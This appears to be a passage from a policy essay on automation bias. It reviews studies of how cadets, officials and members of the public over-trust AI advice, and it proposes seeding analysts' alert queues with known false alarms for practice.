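The West Point results are the main evidence that military education helps people resist wrong advice. The cadets take courses on warfighting and AI, and they fell for wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But the experiment compared two existing groups rather than assigning people to training, so Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the cause. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% right in practice rounds against 52% for the public. Guessing gives 50%, so many of the public participants had good reason to take advice. The cadets still fell for wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.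 But knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who made the mistake, so if training is the explanation, the useful part may be general practice in making decisions rather than lessons about AI.

A little training could even do harm, because in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) people with slight experience of AI were the most prone to over-rely on it, and those who knew more were less so. Hughes and colleagues recommend introductory briefings for ministers and officials. These would be safer if they included examples of errors stated with confidence, taken from the kinds of systems the officials will encounter.

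#### How much does a track record help?

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, once participants learned whether the chatbot's answer was right, the confidence and source indicators no longer made any measurable difference to their trust. Learning that the answer was wrong reduced trust by 1.4 points on the five-point scale, and learning that it was right raised trust by about 0.5.

That supports the view that performance matters more than presentation, but these participants were judging performance from a single answer, which is almost no evidence of a system's reliability. The launcher detector would get its first alert right about one time in seven, and a commander who saw it do so might trust it for months. Some of Hughes and colleagues' participants also asked how a model could earn credibility if it had no dependable record, for instance because it suited only one very specific context.

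Feedback does not always produce good judgement either. Participants in Li and colleagues' second experiment overcorrected after seeing how the AI had performed on practice tasks. A long run of success carries the opposite risk. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As detectors improve, analysts will probably get less practice at rejecting their outputs.

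Agencies could supply that practice deliberately. Airport X-ray software already inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags to test screeners and keep them alert. An imagery desk could add old false alarms whose contents are known to the analyst's queue of new alerts, and tell the analyst the answer immediately after each decision. Adding six a day would give the desk 60 cases in ten working days, enough to estimate to within about ten percentage points how often its analysts reject a false alert. The desk should remove the inserted images before anyone writes a report from the queue.
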